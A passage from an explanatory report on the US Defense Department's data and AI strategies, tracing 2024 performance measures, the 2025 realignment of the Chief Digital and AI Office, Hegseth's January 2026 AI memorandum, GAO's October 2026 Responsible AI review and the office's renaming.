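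In August 2024, DoD promised to code the roles by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. A year later, GAO still listed two of its three recommendations as open and the third as partly done. DoD's personnel plan had adopted the strategy's phrase "digital talent" but still used "innovation workforce" as well.

### Joint command and control

Hicks said the strategy would help DoD achieve Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the military services and with allies. She described CJADC2 as a set of concepts, technologies, policies and talent rather than a single system DoD was buying. CJADC2 depends heavily on the data at the base of the pyramid, because a ship cannot use an aircraft's data on a target unless the two systems describe the target in compatible ways and the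 ship has permission to access the data.

The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) gives some results for the year to 30 September 2024, which was mostly after the strategy's launch. One target was to deal with barriers to data sharing within an average of 180 days. DoD had no times to report because it introduced the system for tracking those barriers only at the end of the year.

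DoD also wanted to bring two data capabilities into regular use in work with allies, but achieved neither. It blamed the difficulty of matching data tags, digital policies and identity checks across several defence networks, which are problems that VAULTIS was meant to address in 2020. A year is a short time to solve them among several countries, but the result shows that they remained.

### Measures of data and decisions

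The CDAO was responsible for several objectives in the performance report that have almost the same names as the strategy's goals. These objectives are the closest thing to a published scorecard for the strategy's first year.

| Measure, fiscal year 2024 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data products built by the product teams | 5 | 46 |
| Priority uses of data linked to source systems | 60% | 76% |
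| Priority data sources that met their targeted completion rate | 50% | 49% |
| Senior governance meetings that used analytics | 55% | 27% |
| Responsible AI lines of effort completed | 56% | 55% |
| Average days to adopt new tools from industry and universities | 60.75 | 63 |

DoD singled out the 46 data products as one of its best results. But the number of products does not measure whether they are accurate or used, and beating the target ninefold suggests that the target was too low. The links to source systems are more encouraging because a direct link can remove the delays of monthly or quarterly data collection, though it cannot correct errors in the source.

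The completion rate rose from 40% the year before, which is the clearest sign of progress. It is hard to interpret, however, because "completion" could refer to the data in a source or to the work of preparing it. The Responsible AI figure corresponds to 35 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 Pathway.

DoD labels the adoption time as running from "problem conception to capability delivery", but in the middle of the year it changed the calculation to end when it awarded a contract. A tool could therefore count as adopted before anybody had used it. DoD also warned that the sample was small.

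Decisions are the hardest thing to measure, as Martell had admitted to Congress. The closest indicator is the share of senior governance meetings that used analytics, and DoD reached only half its target. Even a higher share would not show that officials made better decisions, because they can look at a dashboard and then do what they had already planned.

The annual financial audit is one independent check on some of DoD's records. The Department of Defense reported that for 2024 the Inspector General could not obtain enough evidence to give an opinion on the department's accounts, which covered about $4.1 trillion in assets. Of the 28 parts of DoD that had their own audits, nine got a clean opinion. The audit tests records of money and property, including supplies, so it is a fair test of whether DoD can trust its business data, but it does not cover the images and sensor readings that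 combat systems need.

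## The 2026 AI strategy and what remains of the pyramid

### The CDAO loses its direct line

On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Until then the office had reported directly to Feinberg. Hicks had set up that direct line in December 2021 to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), which called Feinberg's change "an effective demotion".

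Feinberg wanted one official to run AI research, strategy and fielding. A defence official promised that the move would add no layers of review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, expected the force to conclude that AI was no longer a priority. He also noted that Feinberg had not mentioned the combatant commands, which had been testing the office's tools. Michael Horowitz, a former DoD policy official, thought the move would work only if AI had enough momentum in the services to do without a powerful central office.

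The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, also offered a discouraging precedent. It had once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought that this "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress later gave the unit a direct line to the secretary.

The office has not been neglected so far. Within five months it had wide new powers over data. Andrew Mapes, its deputy head, said that the move sent "strong signals" about AI's priority, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes works for Michael, so he had little freedom to disagree, but the office's new powers support his claim. GAO later found that the restructuring had delayed hiring for Responsible AI.

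### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Feinberg had also given Michael 60 days to deliver a new AI strategy. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) on 9 January 2026, almost three months after that deadline. It is a six-page memorandum, one of three that DoD issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

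Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, meaning that DoD would redesign its work as if today's AI had existed from the start, instead of adding AI to old procedures. He told the CDAO to begin with seven "pace-setting projects". Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
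| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents support decisions from campaign planning to the kill chain |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | AI improves simulations and links them to development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | DoD turns technical intelligence into weapons in hours, not years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | DoD deters opponents with changing pressure instead of fixed postures |
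| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Three million staff get leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | DoD works out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has a single accountable leader, reports every month, and had six months to give its intended users a first demonstration. Every military department, combatant command and agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these.

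Hegseth expected the projects to build the foundations as they progressed, so that data, computing power and policies developed for one project would become available to everyone. This is closer to Rogati's advice than the 2023 strategy was, but she meant starting with a narrow problem, not one as broad as managing a battle.

Two of the orders apply well beyond the seven projects. The CDAO must arrange with vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and DoD must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Michael must also run a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, including much of DoD's own guidance on AI.

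The administration's case for speed is that commercial models improve so fast that a slow buyer always has old ones. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael has also argued that DoD historically used too little AI. Earlier findings by Task Force Lima and CSIS about DoD's slowness support him.

Hegseth went further and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He did not estimate either risk. The balance between them surely differs between a tool that drafts emails and one that proposes targets, but the same 30-day rule applies to both.

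The memorandum has far more deadlines than the 2023 strategy but, like it, no budget figures.

### Is the 2023 strategy still in force?

Hegseth did not mention the 2023 strategy. He ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum, which implies that some of that guidance would survive.

DoD does not appear to have cancelled the strategy since then. The government usually ends policies of this kind openly. GAO recorded that the 2023 strategy superseded the 2018 and 2020 strategies, and FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo* reports that President Trump rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI when he issued his own in 2026.

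Parts of DoD still treat the 2023 strategy as in effect. The Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, cleared its own AI strategy for publication in April and cited both the 2023 and 2026 strategies as authority. It kept the VAULTIS properties and a "decentralized, domain-driven approach" to data from the older documents, and took its preference for vendors that allow any lawful use from the 2026 strategy. In October 2026, GAO still used the present tense to describe what the 2023 strategy directs components to do.

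Most likely, the 2023 strategy still applies where Hegseth gave no orders, such as on the seven dimensions of data quality, and his orders take precedence where the two conflict.

### Data and analytics

The bottom of the pyramid came through best. Hegseth counted operational data from two decades of war among America's main advantages, and he ordered the CDAO to enforce the "DoD Data Decrees". These five rules date from the deputy secretary's 2021 memorandum. The Department of Defense told its components to:

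- share data as widely as possible, as a resource of the whole department;
- list data in a common catalogue, with descriptions of how to connect to it;
- let software retrieve it through open, automated interfaces;
- store it in ways that do not tie it to particular hardware or software;
- protect it with the best industry practice on access, monitoring and encryption.

The Defense Innovation Board (2024) found that the decrees had "proven difficult to operationalize" across the components, and blamed unfocused implementation.

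Hegseth's remedy was to make it harder for components to refuse data requests. The CDAO may now order the release of any DoD data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. A component that turns down a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. Components also had 30 days to hand over their data catalogues. These rules are much stronger than the 2023 approach, which relied on consensus.

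But the decrees concern access to data, not its accuracy. Under the new rules, a developer could obtain the hypothetical air base's spare-parts records within days, but they would still overstate the stock. Wider access might help indirectly, because more people would notice the errors, but Hegseth set no target for fixing them.

The middle layer gets little attention. The AI memorandum does not mention the dashboards that Martell had favoured. According to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, a companion memorandum split Advana, DoD's analytics platform, into three teams. One expands the core data layer under the name War Data Platform, another supports the financial audit, and the third sorts through the remaining applications.

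### Governance and assurance

The CDAO Council worked by consensus, while the Barrier Removal Board's main power is to remove requirements. Hegseth did not tell the board to replace the safeguards it waives.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, argued in *Governance as a “Blocker”* that this turns oversight into a "negotiable exception". She also worried about who would exercise this discretion, since retirements, buyouts and layoffs were shrinking DoD's acquisition workforce.

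A different criticism is that the board is too weak for its purpose. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, which makes a 30-day deadline unrealistic. Courtney also points out that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise. It does not create a standing process for one service to accept a model that another has already approved.

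Hegseth's position on testing is less clear. He wrote that DoD must eliminate "blockers to" several things, including data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. He may have wanted faster testing, just as he wanted more data sharing and hiring. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle, and Tillipman reads it that way.

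Hegseth's earlier cuts make her reading more plausible. In May 2025 he ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions. The order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He argued that many of its functions were redundant. The services still run many tests of their own, but the cut left fewer people to check their results.

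Congress has set some limits that the board cannot waive. Courtney notes that the defence authorisation act of December 2025 requires a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI, and a team to develop standards for assessing models, including testing procedures and principles for ethical use. Trump's national security memorandum also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to FedAgent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Assurance therefore still has a basis in law and presidential policy, but Hegseth's strategy supports it much less than the 2023 strategy did.

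The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues for caution more broadly, saying the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems DoD is adopting and how safe and effective they are. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the board is removing pointless paperwork or useful checks.

### Responsible AI

Hegseth changed the top of the pyramid, Responsible AI, the most. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he added two requirements. The first bars DoD from using models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and he gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The second requires DoD to use models free of vendor policies that may limit lawful military uses, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

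He did not repeal the five ethical principles of 2020, and GAO still uses them to define Responsible AI. The new requirements address different concerns, so a model could meet both requirements and still be unreliable, or impossible to shut off when it behaves in unintended ways.

Objectivity is reasonable to want because commanders need accurate answers, but it is hard to measure outside questions of fact. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity would mean for a judgment of an adversary's intentions.

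The Department of the Air Force put the case for "any lawful use" well, arguing that American law, not the policies of private companies, should govern how the military uses AI. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and a vendor that withdrew its model in the middle of an operation could endanger troops. The weakness in this argument is that there is little law on military AI. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government is also the first interpreter of what is lawful, and often the only one at the time. A contractor who disagrees usually has to wait until long after the event for a remedy.

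The requirement led to a dispute with Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, which refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. DoD designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February 2026, and Anthropic challenged this in court. On 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

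### Do ready-made models make the pyramid obsolete?

GenAI.mil is the best evidence against the pyramid. DoD launched the platform in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The CDAO (2026) reported that by June 2026 more than 1.6 million people in the department had used it, over half of the intended three million. Like the units in Task Force Lima's pilots, these users did not have to wait for clean data. On this view, DoD spent years preparing a foundation that the most widely used AI doesn't need.

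The figure is the number of people who have used the platform, perhaps only once, and it does not show that their work improved. Still, with so many users, at least some probably found it useful. The objection holds for general office work.

It is much weaker once a model has to use DoD's own information. In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching DoD policies, from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil. GAMECHANGER's answers are limited by the quality of the policies in its collection. If it retrieved one of the outdated documents the Inspector General found, it could send a user to an office that no longer exists.

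Such errors are more harmful when agents act on them. If a chatbot overstates the number of pumps at the air base, a mechanic may find the empty shelf and correct the number. An agent authorized to order parts might rely on that number before anyone has checked it, and buy more pumps too late. Two of Hegseth's seven projects are about building agents.

Adapting models also takes data. In Courtney's example, a Navy model trained on sonar recordings is no use to the Army without Army data. If the Army labels its data differently or stores it in another format, engineers have to convert it before they can retrain the model.

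Even a model that nobody retrains needs test data. DoD's rules require this data to be independent of the contractor's training data, because a model may do well on examples it has already seen. A vendor therefore cannot supply everything DoD needs to check the vendor's product. To approve new models within 30 days and still test them properly, DoD needs good test sets ready before each release, which makes the base of the pyramid more urgent.

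Hegseth's measures of success could hide these problems. He told the CDAO to track usage and mission impact, and to base future funding mainly on the results. Usage is easy to count, but people may keep using a tool that gives convenient wrong answers. To measure mission impact, DoD needs reliable records of what happened after people used the tool.

### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO published a review of Responsible AI in DoD on 14 October 2026. It surveyed 10 components, including all the military services except the Coast Guard, and asked each about one use of AI. DoD had reported 378 uses as of February 2026, and officials thought the true total was probably higher, so GAO warned that the sample could not represent the department. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It therefore cannot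 show the effects of the January 2026 strategy.

Nine of the 10 components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. But when asked about particular systems, four components said that none of the requirements for their system matched DoD's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent complained that vendors disclose too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. DoD will meet this problem more often as it relies more on commercial models.

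GAO's findings about the CDAO itself do not depend on the sample:

- The Responsible AI division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, a figure that Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, also reports. Officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during the restructuring.
- In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 Pathway were incomplete.
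- The council that coordinates Responsible AI across DoD did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter.

If 29 lines of effort were incomplete, 35 were complete, the same number that DoD's performance report had implied for September 2024. Unless the CDAO changed how it counts, it finished none in about a year and a half.

Neither the realignment nor Hegseth's strategy can explain all of this, because the council stopped meeting before the change of administration. It resumed in the month of the realignment. Officials blamed the gap on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. DoD agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but EconoTimes reported that GAO had set no date for either.

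### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies under his order, so the change does not mean that DoD has systems more intelligent than people. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts called the term more aspirational than accurate.

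Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, called its new name "a clear signal" of DoD's direction and said that existing programmes would continue. These include the War Data Platform, so the office is still responsible for the data layer, although its name now refers only to AI.

The redesigned website gives the public less information than the old one did. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 24 November that the site names only Stanley and Mapes. Vincent also asked who now directs the Maven Smart System, the office's main software for command and intelligence, but DoD's spokespeople would not confirm a name.
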